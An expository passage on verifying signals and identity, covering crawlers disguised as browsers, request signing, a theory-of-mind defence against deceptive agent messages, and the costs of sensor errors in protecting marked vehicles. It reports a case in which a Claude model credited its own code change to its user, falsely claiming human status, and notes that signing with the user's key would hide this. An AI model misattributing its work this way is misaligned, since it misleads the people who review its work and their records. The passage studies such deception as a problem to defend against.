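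Websites have a similar problem with crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically. A crawler normally identifies itself with a line of text that any program can copy. In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawler as an ordinary Chrome browser on sites that had blocked it. Perplexity disputed the accusation.

One response is Web Bot Auth, in which an automated agent signs its requests and its operator publishes the key for checking them. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025. Signing stops a stranger's program from posing as OpenAI's, but a program can still pose as a human by leaving its requests unsigned, because human visitors do not sign theirs. A site could prevent this by demanding credentials from everyone, but that would shut out many honest visitors.

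In the case Anthropic reported in June 2026, a Claude model made the same kind of claim to human status when it credited a code change to its user. A signature tied to the agent's own account would expose the false claim. But if the agent signed with the user's key, the claim would carry a valid signature.

### Checking the sender's behaviour

Receivers can also compare a signal with their other observations. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, tried this in the grid-exploration task that Blumenkamp and Prorok had used. Each agent trusted all the others at first. When a teammate reported what it saw, the agent worked out what it would do in the teammate's place and compared this with the teammate's next move. If the move made little sense given the report, the agent trusted that teammate less and became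 less likely to use its messages.

This protected the team about as well as a separately trained message filter at its best, and needed no extra training. But the agents could see each other's moves and expected honest teammates to follow the same policy as themselves, and neither advantage exists between enemies. A careful deceiver also behaves consistently until the betrayal, as the convoy did by moving like a medical evacuation.

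Other sensors can help when they measure something that is hard to disguise, such as a vehicle's weight, but they also make mistakes that harm honest senders. Suppose an army meets 10,000 marked vehicles, of which 100 are false. Its sensor flags 80 percent of the false vehicles and 5 percent of the genuine ones, which comes to 80 false vehicles and 495 genuine ones. With the earlier values for a white flag, where the receiver gains 1 point by honouring a true signal and loses 9 by honouring a false one, the army gains 225 points by refusing protection to every flagged vehicle. If the passengers of each genuine vehicle lose 20 points when they are refused protection, they lose 9,900 points in total.

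The army's calculation leaves out those 9,900 points, just as a faker's reward leaves out the harm to later senders. An agent trained to decide when to honour signals would therefore become too suspicious unless its developers counted the losses of the people it wrongly refused.

The army need not attack a vehicle that the sensor flags. It could order the vehicle to stop at a distance and send someone to inspect it, much as soldiers tell a surrendering enemy to show open hands. That would delay 495 genuine vehicles, and some patients may die as a result, but far fewer than if the army opened fire. Checking a digital signature would cause even less delay, but armies may come to treat a missing signature as a warning sign. Swissinfo quotes Stéphane Duguin, who runs a foundation that helps protect aid organisations online, as saying that some of these organisations may lack the money or skills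 to adopt the digital emblem. Their hospitals have the same legal protection as any others, but an agent that treats unsigned markers as probably false would put them in more danger than they faced before the digital emblem existed.
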